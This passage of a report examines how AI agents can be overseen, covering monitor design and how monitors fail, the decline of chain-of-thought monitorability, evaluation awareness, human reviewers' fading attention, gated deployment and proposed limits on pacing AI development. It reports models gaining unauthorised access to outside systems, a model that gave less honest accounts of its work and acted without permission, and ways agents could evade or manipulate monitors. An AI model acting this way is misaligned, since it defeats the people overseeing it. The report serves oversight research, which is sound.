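If these expectations are right, monitors built before the agents arrive will be worse than those built later. But a weaker monitor may still be worth using in the meantime, as OpenAI's existing one might have been in July. A developer could also use each new model as a monitor before using it as an agent, though the model might miss the errors it tends to make.

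Using AI as an overseer has other drawbacks. A more capable monitor costs more to run, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies may weaken oversight by choosing a cheaper model or having it do less work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that agents might manipulate or corrupt an AI overseer, so someone would have to oversee it too.

### Standards that come too early

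Companies can get stuck with a poor safeguard just as they can with an unsafe protocol. Suppose they agree on a registry that gives one ID to each design of agent, and later realise that every running copy needs its own. By then, thousands of companies may have written software that relies on the old IDs, and few will want to change first.

Early rules also become outdated, as the first stock market circuit breakers did within nine years. Agents could make a rule obsolete much sooner. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* notes that regulation develops over years or decades, while agents can change their strategies in hours or minutes. It suggests that some rules may have to adjust automatically, but this raises the question of who is accountable for a rule that changes without human review.

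An early standard may also favor the companies that wrote it over everyone else. Chan and colleagues warn that a leading developer could benefit from an ID or reputation system that doesn't work with its competitors' agents. Businesses that depend on advertising might prefer a communication protocol that makes it hard for agents to block ads.

One remedy is to make a standard easy to replace. OpenAI says it expects to revise its safety framework regularly to avoid keeping obsolete methods. A standard for agents could include a revision procedure from the start, which the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA lacked. It could also expire on a set date unless its users renew it.

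Agents may also adapt to new standards more easily than older software. Chan and colleagues describe a protocol in which agents use ordinary language to negotiate a more efficient format for their messages. Companies might then be able to change formats without rewriting every agent. This adaptability would help less with identity, where the hard part is getting people to trust whoever issues the IDs.

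If nobody writes a standard, companies will still adopt protocols, and the ones they choose may have no safeguards. The danger of setting a standard too early is therefore a better argument for small trials and regular revision than for waiting.

### Capture of central oversight

Tomašev and colleagues admit that their layers need some central enforcement, and that someone could capture it. In their design, the central system could respond to a breach of trust by revoking an agent's identity, freezing its owner's deposit and referring its whole history to investigators. A company that gained control of the system could use these powers to shut out a competitor, and a government could use them against its critics. Tomašev and colleagues also consider the possibility of a patchwork AGI taking over the system.

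Waiting could make capture of the oversight system more likely, even if it gives people time to learn what powers the system needs and how to limit them. After a disaster, a government may give a new agency broad powers in a hurry. Control of the system is also worth less while few businesses depend on agents, and people may find it easier then to agree on who should appoint its managers.

Dividing oversight powers would reduce the danger at any stage. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to be able to investigate and intervene. They also suggest that licensed auditors and insurers could compete to check whether agents meet public safety goals. However, auditors who compete for customers may become lenient, and certificates can be unreliable, as TRUSTe's weak checks on privacy policies showed. Dividing authority among many organisations can also cause delays, as it did with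 the stock markets' consolidated audit trail. These problems have more to do with how to organise the system than when to build it.

### Benefits lost through delay

Delaying capable agents until oversight is ready also delays any useful work they would do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that strict requirements could hold back beneficial AI. OpenAI cites access to AI's benefits as one of its reasons for iterative deployment, though the company also profits from releasing its models. Croy argues more generally that accepting less control over technology in return for speed can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS.

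People can build a safeguard early without delaying the use of agents. For example, engineers can work on a registry of agents while businesses continue to use agents without one. The benefits of using agents in the meantime are lost only if people hold agents back until the registry is ready.

Oversight can also bring some of the benefits of agents sooner. Chan and colleagues argue that businesses may avoid agents if they can't supervise them or get compensation when something goes wrong. They compare this with HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web connections, which made people willing to pay for things online. A company that hesitates to let agents make payments might start if it had a reliable way to reverse mistakes.

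### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They therefore want governments to concentrate instead on resilience, which means preparing to limit and repair damage, including from failures that nobody predicted. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' systems and share their weaknesses.

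This approach still requires some early oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor support better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also discuss technical controls, including circuit breakers and limits on what an AI system can access. For groups of agents, their approach would prioritize safeguards that are useful whatever goes wrong over a central system designed around one prediction about how agents will develop.

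Resilience works well when people notice a failure and can recover from it, as stock exchanges did after the 2010 flash crash. It works less well for damage that is irreversible or stays hidden for years. Relying on it also leaves people less time to prepare if businesses adopt agents faster than they adopted electricity.

### Is it worth building now?

A simple calculation can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose a group of companies has to decide whether to build a shared monitor now or in two years, and building it costs 10 (all numbers here are invented). If they build it now, there is a 60% chance that agents will change so much that the companies have to rebuild it at the same cost. The expected cost of building now is 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16.

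If they wait, they will know enough to build the monitor correctly the first time, at a cost of 10. But in the meantime they will suffer the harm it would have prevented. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if that expected harm is below 6.

If a safeguard costs C to build or rebuild, and building it early means a probability p of having to rebuild it, waiting is cheaper when the expected harm from waiting is below p × C. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

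| Assumption | Cost of building now | Cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 10 + harm | 6 |
| Rebuilding costs only 3 | 11.8 | 10 + harm | 1.8 |
| Building later costs 14, because companies have to change more systems | 16 | 14 + harm | 2 |
| The early monitor prevents only half the harm | 16 + half the harm | 10 + harm | 12 |

The case for waiting is much weaker if the monitor is easy to rebuild, which supports Collingridge's advice to choose things that are easy to correct. The last row supports the doubt that anyone can design a monitor for behaviour that hasn't been seen yet. If the early version misses half of what matters, the companies have less reason to build it.

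Croy would object that nobody can know these numbers early enough. In 1908, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy also argues that even if we are certain to make some mistakes, that doesn't justify spending heavily on correcting them, because they might be rare or trivial. But people are seldom completely ignorant. Croy notes that people in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could predict the effects of the car. Similarly, companies already know that a purchasing agent may overspend, though they know much less about what a large network of agents will do.

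Companies can therefore make a separate estimate for each safeguard. A log might cost 2, with only a 20% chance that they would have to replace it. Waiting would be better only if the expected harm from waiting were below 0.4. A detector for a behaviour that is suspected but hasn't been observed might cost 8, with a 90% chance that they would have to rebuild it. The limit would then be 7.2. The same companies could sensibly build the log now and the detector later.

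Rare disasters make the decision much harder. Suppose that, in the original example, waiting usually causes harm of only 1 but has a 1% chance of causing an accident with harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, which is well above 6, so the companies should build now. But 99 times out of 100, companies that waited would lose only 11 in total and believe they had made the right choice. They could learn little from several quiet years about whether it was safe to wait.

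The answer also depends on the probability of the accident, which nobody can measure accurately. Waiting would be better if the probability were 0.4%, which makes the expected harm about 5, but building now would be better at 0.6%, which makes it about 7. If the early monitor prevented only half the harm, waiting would be slightly better even at 1%. So the companies would need to know whether an imperfect monitor could stop the rare accident in particular, since it accounts for most of the expected harm.

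Even this calculation applies only to accidents that the companies can pay for and recover from, and some harm can't be repaired. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a robot and injures someone, which no rollback can undo. If an accident left people unable to control the agents, they also couldn't use what they had learned. Collingridge favoured learning by trial and error, but according to Genus and Stirling, he also thought people should avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps.

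## Does early oversight keep working as agents improve?

Early oversight of AI agents may stop working as the agents improve, because much of it relies on features of current models that new models may lack. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning, for instance, works only while the agent writes down the reasoning that matters. A company that builds such a monitor early may have to rebuild it several times, after first noticing that the old one is failing.

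Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions when a company installs it, and that each new model it monitors raises the miss rate by half. After four new models, the unchanged monitor misses about 25%, but a certificate from the first year would still list the rate as 5%.

### What current oversight relies on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how monitorability might change. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis.

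They considered three kinds of oversight. Auditors test a model for worrying behaviour before release, monitors watch it in use, and investigators work out what happened after an incident.

| Kind of oversight | What it relies on now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Models that behave in tests as they would in real use | Models that recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
| Monitoring | Models that reason in readable text on hard tasks | Models that need less written reasoning, or designs that reason entirely in internal states |
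| Investigation | Memories and messages stored as text, and logs complete enough to reproduce what happened | Memory in formats people can't read, and models that keep learning between sessions |

The last row matters most for groups of agents. People could trace the imaginary mailing list in the AI Village because the agents used a text chat and a named file. If agents exchanged memories as strings of numbers, investigators might have a complete log and still not know what one agent had told another. Also, if a model keeps learning, the version that investigators question may no longer be the version that acted.

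Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken, and concluded that its foundations are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They use "likely" to mean a 55% to 75% chance that a development becomes as severe as they describe before AI fully automates AI research. These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether designs that reason internally will replace today's designs, which reason in text.

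UK AISI says in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, its summary of the study, that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's models. But developers rarely track the properties those techniques depend on, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

### What testers measured by December

The institute then began measuring these properties in new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Part of what was forecast in May has therefore been observed, though by the same institute that made the forecast.

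One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only written reasoning would reveal little about how Astra reached those answers, though solving a competition problem is very different from planning something harmful.

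In another test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. Such a high rate makes it hard to find out whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior, which the result alone doesn't show. Auditors would want to compare cases in which the model suspected a test with cases in which it didn't, but a batch of 500 would contain only about 20 without the suspicion.

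In its own audit, Anthropic used readouts of the audited model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how those choices changed, or by how much.

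A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent may be more dangerous when it wrongly believes nothing is at stake than when it wrongly believes someone is watching.

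Developers have reported the same trend in their own models, and their reports are credible because such admissions could hurt sales. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" (a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes as it works). Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though it found the written reasoning still legible and informative.

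The trend may also continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect two rough indicators of monitorability: how well models reason without writing, and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over writing. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

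OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the July agents, which often described their actions in plain words. Davies and Bearman point out that the monitor protects against a similar incident only as long as models keep describing their actions this way.

### Slowing the decline

Developers can preserve some of what oversight relies on, but they have to decide to before they train a model. Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative sources, such as written reasoning, out of training. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write something else without changing what it does. They also recommend that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and include forecasts in their risk assessments so that safety arguments don't "silently expire".

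Outsiders would need regular figures to check whether reasoning-based monitoring was working. Davies and Bearman identify five conditions it depends on and propose one indicator for each. The written reasoning must exist and be necessary for hard tasks, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. When they audited Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, no company reported all five indicators, though each indicator had been reported by at least one company.

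Publishing the figures may not be enough to get developers to preserve readable reasoning. Doing so could make their models perform somewhat worse, and each developer may hesitate to accept that unless its competitors do too. Davies and Bearman observe that OpenAI released Astra despite the decline it had reported, which suggests that damage to a company's reputation is a weak deterrent.

### Attention and skill

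People who oversee agents can also get worse at it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are less prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, and that overseeing them gradually weakens the abilities needed to oversee them.

As agents improve, reviewers' attention is the first thing to weaken, and they approve more requests by reflex. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests a day. If 1 in 100 is harmful, the reviewer sees about two a day and has good reason to stay alert. If better agents reduce this to 1 in 10,000, the reviewer sees one about every 50 working days and may approve it by habit. The improved agents still cause far less harm overall, but human review contributes less than before.

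Reviewers' skill declines more slowly. In the bank example, analysts who spent years reading company filings might sense that Agent C's revenue figure is wrong. Their successors, who have only ever reviewed the agents' reports, may never learn to do this. A bank's reviewers could go from excellent to poor in the ten years after it installs its agents, even if it keeps the same number of people in the same jobs.

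Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on existing research into automation, human judgement and the use of AI, and ran no new experiment. The studies they cite vary in relevance. One found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, which bears directly on oversight. Another measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from supervising agents. The claim that reviewers' attention declines has better support than any particular estimate of how quickly they lose their skills.

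Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people might not learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. A search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan that keeps changing. Agents also improve so quickly that by the time users have adapted to one, it may have been replaced. The second reason is stronger, because people can learn to supervise complicated machinery if it stays the same for long enough.

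Employers can address both problems. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take turns at the work, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. An employer could also check whether reviewers are spending less time on each request while approving just as many. This monitoring would be workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and managers might use the data to judge staff instead of the oversight. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

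### Responsibility without authority

An attentive expert still needs the power to act. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt it at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is little use to people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They say overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time.

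Without the time, information and authority to check an agent's work, the user becomes what Passi and Singh, borrowing an existing term, call a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the user takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely. For example, an employee might approve an agent's work under a daily quota, with no access to its logs and no right to stop the project, and still be held responsible for the result. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and the organisations that use them to give reviewers time, training and authority.

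Their evidence comes from fieldwork that included a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test how well coding agents perform ordinary scientific tasks. The researchers examine the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching them work, so we can learn more from the fieldwork there about reconstructing an agent's work than about stopping it in time. Laboratory scientists have unusual expertise and a professional duty to question their methods, so if they struggle to follow what an agent did, most office workers will probably find it harder. Passi co-wrote both this study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

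### Seventy-three days of reading

Even ideal reviewers would have too much to read. The July incident at OpenAI produced about 70,000 agent messages. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours to read them all.

Anthropic's search for unauthorised access was much larger, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The table uses the same 30 seconds for each transcript, which is a low estimate because a transcript can be much longer than a message.

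| Material | Hours at 30 seconds each | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 messages | 583 | 73 |
| A 1% sample of those messages | 6 | Less than 1 |
| 9.2 million transcripts | About 77,000 | About 9,600 |
| 481 million transcripts | About 4 million | About 500,000 |

Seventy-three people could read all 70,000 messages in a day, but each would see fewer than a thousand, so they might all miss a plan that agents had worked out over many messages. Reading a random sample takes less work but is likely to miss rare events. If ten of the messages revealed an intrusion, a 1% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

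Developers use AI to monitor AI. A researcher quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* said that agents generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them any other way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with detectors reading a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, then AI investigators, and finally people, who respond.

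If such a system forwarded 1% of the 70,000 messages, one person could read those 700 in a day but would rely on the software to screen the other 69,300.

### Checking the monitors

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that people have good reason to trust them.

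Even a careful search can miss relevant transcripts. Anthropic first used an AI agent to find transcripts to review, scanned about 141,000 of them and identified three incidents. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the agent had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A much wider search then found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring, although staff already knew about all four when they ran it.

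To test whether a monitor detects what it should, researchers need examples that people have already identified. UK AISI tested a monitor for models that cheat in evaluations this way. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on cheating they had found by hand. They still treat its counts as minimums.

A convincing test of a monitor takes many known failures. If a monitor catches all of 100 cases, its true miss rate could still be 3%, because a monitor with that miss rate would pass the test about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Evaluators would need about 300 cases to show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. The result applies only to failures like those in the test and to the model that produced them, so evaluators would have to collect new cases as models change. They would also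 need people who can recognise a failure without a monitor's help, a skill people may lose as agents take over the work.

Oversight is harder to trust when developers use their own models to build it, as they often do for monitors. Models also help to build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems used to evaluate them. Neither developer is known to have suffered sabotage this way, but an evaluator would want to inspect those systems separately. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outsiders also check how a developer has configured its monitors and whether a model's written reasoning is still a reliable sign of harmful behaviour.

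### Can monitors improve as fast as agents?

The advances that make agents harder to follow can also produce better monitors. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically to read other models' reasoning. On 15,971 examples, it outscored general-purpose models by 1 to 31 points when identifying specific features of the reasoning, and by 12 to 28 points on broader judgements. It also worked on reasoning from models it hadn't seen in training. A developer that has only tried a general-purpose model as its monitor may therefore be able to improve its monitoring considerably.

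Some changes to agents may weaken oversight less than people fear. To save money, developers often train models to reason more briefly, which could leave monitors with less to read. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that this training doesn't always make a model's reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. But the experiments left out the tasks closest to what groups of agents do, long ones with hidden objectives, because the models the researchers could train couldn't complete them reliably.

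In terms of Davies and Bearman's conditions, a better monitor like OwlSight is more likely to catch harm that appears in the text, but it can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

Safeguards that don't depend on how a model reasons should last longer. A spending limit in a bank's payment system blocks an oversized transfer whether or not the agent explains itself, and a log of payments remains readable after the bank changes models. Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum. Such monitoring works when the harmful step is obvious, such as a large transfer, and much less well when each step looks like ordinary work. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

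Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Simple detectors of this kind are already in use, including at OpenAI, and Anthropic uses more advanced readouts in its audits. In a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor calls such methods a promising backstop but writes that the more advanced ones are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. If written reasoning stopped being informative next year, developers would have to rely on these tools before they were ready.

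## Can the use of agents be held back until oversight is ready?

A gate holds back the use of agents until a stated safeguard is working, so a late safeguard delays the agents instead of leaving them unsupervised. Biologists accepted such gates when they matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. For agents, the gate may be software that blocks an action, a developer's own policy or a law.

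### Opening a closed market in stages

In the virtual economy that Tomašev and colleagues propose, agents could at first trade with each other but could not directly reach the open internet, real financial systems or critical infrastructure. Outside data would come in through vetted gateways, and people would check code, payments and messages before these had any effect outside. Complete insulation would be safest, but it would leave agents able to do little useful work. The researchers therefore prefer a permeable sandbox, in which operators define, monitor and control every channel in and out.

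They call the conflict between safety and usefulness the leakage problem. The market is valuable because agents can affect the real world, but each channel that lets them do so could also let a dangerous capability escape or a failure spread. In the financial report example, Agent B might search only a stored copy of company filings. Adding a live news feed would make the reports more current, but a hostile article could then mislead the agent. If the bank later let Agent A send reports straight to clients, any errors would reach them before anyone at the bank read the report.

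A gate can also restrict agents it has already let in. The proposed market would quarantine an agent and cap its resources if it began creating other agents unusually fast or its test scores suddenly jumped. Such a gate could catch a patchwork AGI, because it doesn't depend on the release of a new model.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that a capable group might manipulate the people who check its outputs or overwhelm them with requests. They suggest trying several market designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. But a good record inside the sandbox is limited evidence about the next stage, which exposes agents to hostile web pages that the sandbox blocks. Operators would have to test each new channel separately, for example by planting misleading articles in a trial news feed before connecting the real one.

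### When can a purchasing agent skip approval?

A company can hold back its own agents by requiring approval for their actions. Experts convened by Singapore in May 2026 recommend graduated autonomy, in which people relax these approvals as an agent proves reliable. How much checking remains depends on how risky an action is and whether it can be reversed.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent prepares 100 orders a day. Checking them all at three minutes each would take five hours, so managers will want to check fewer.

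| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Prepare orders, each of which a person approves | A complete log, and reviewers who catch at least 80% of planted bad orders |
| Partial approval | Place orders of up to $500 with known suppliers; people approve the rest and check 20% of the small orders afterwards | 3,000 orders without a serious error, a payment system that blocks test orders over the limit, and a working way to halt the agent and cancel orders |
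| Sampled review | Place the same small orders, of which people check only 5%; they still approve the rest | 600 checked small orders without a serious error, and proof that suppliers accept cancellations |

An agent that makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 orders has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 orders without one. A clean run of that length, which takes 30 working days, is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the same run is good evidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 800. If one error occurred during the run, the company would need about 4,700 orders in total to reach the original standard.

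The sampling rate determines how much damage the agent can do if it later goes wrong. If people check a share *s* of orders at random, the agent will place an average of 1/*s* bad orders by the time they check one, which is 5 at a 20% sampling rate and 20 at 5%. With a $500 limit on each order, the company's average loss before it noticed would be at most $2,500 at the 20% rate and $10,000 at the 5% rate. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the bad orders they checked, the $10,000 would rise to $12,500.

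A company can decide how large a loss it can afford and calculate from that the share of orders it has to check. The calculation depends on a spending limit, because without one a single bad order could cost more than twenty small ones. It also works only for losses that money can repair.

Trust that an agent earns in one setting may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. With improved models and a second agent acting as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices than it had at first. But in the Wall Street Journal's offices, this improved version lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5.

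The purchasing company should therefore return to full approval when it replaces the agent's model or starts dealing with a new kind of supplier. If it changes models every few months, it will spend much of the time between changes checking every order. It can enforce the stages because every order must go through its payment system. But no outsider makes it keep to them, and managers can skip a stage if they start to find five hours of checking a day too expensive.

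### Promises to hold back a model

Leading developers have their own safety frameworks for deciding when to hold a model back. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological weapons. If tests show that a model has such a capability, the developer is supposed to have the safeguards ready before going further.

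The grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out in early 2025 that these "if-then commitments" rely on accurate tests of what a model can do. Testing each model before release would miss a group of agents that crossed the threshold because of a customer's new orchestrator.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes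 used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will give up an upgrade for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that a developer would let itself fall behind its competitors for those reasons. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers still had a recent model (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). The bar also tested the model itself, so a model could pass even if the businesses using it had no way to oversee a group of agents.

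Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, a potentially more expensive commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that signatories of the November statement cited this decision.

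Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic's reasoning fits that description. Each developer may prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The argument is plausible, but if a developer will pause only when its competitors do, outsiders can no longer rely on its promise without knowing what the competitors will do.

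OpenAI's judgment covered a single model, and the company can judge the next one differently. Anthropic had made a commitment in advance and later dropped it. Each company decides for itself whether to release a model, so outsiders can use these decisions as evidence of how a developer behaves under pressure but can't count on either company to hold back its next model.

### Slowing down together

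Developers might accept a gate that also binds their competitors. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and over 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

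The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a decision to do so. OpenAI supported the letter as a company but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

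In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If everyone kept the promise, developers would not move to more capable models while their monitors were failing.

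The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower values are better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of roughly 2 if the logarithm is natural.

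Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. The proposal therefore has an advantage over a list of dangerous capabilities, because developers could stop at the limit without predicting what lies beyond it.

A limit also has to leave enough time to build the safeguard. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers set a limit 0.05 below the loss of their best model, they would have about 27 months to build the safeguard at the earlier rate, but less than four at the recent rate.

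### What should the limit measure?

In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that pretraining loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that this loss does not capture what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models illustrate this. The scores below, which combine many capabilities, appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, and in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

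| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and the other three models would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also expects developers under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

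Developers could also manipulate the measured perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

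Even honestly reported perplexity figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers the perplexity per piece. Measuring all models on the same text and dividing by the number of characters would correct for much of this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily produce a shared test set.

Kaplan suggests also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring evasion seems the most useful for deciding whether oversight is ready, because it would let developers stop when their monitors were failing, whatever the model's general ability.

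Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which applies to most ways of slowing AI. During a pause, researchers may keep discovering better training methods without using them. Once developers lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, capability could jump, and the safeguards would have to work on agents much stronger than those they were tested on. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it gains time and developers could lift the limit gradually.

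Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing the research itself by moving computing power to other work. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. To prove this, the company would log the purpose of every job on its computers, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Developers who want a shared gate therefore have to build some oversight, including logs and independent auditing, before the gate can work.

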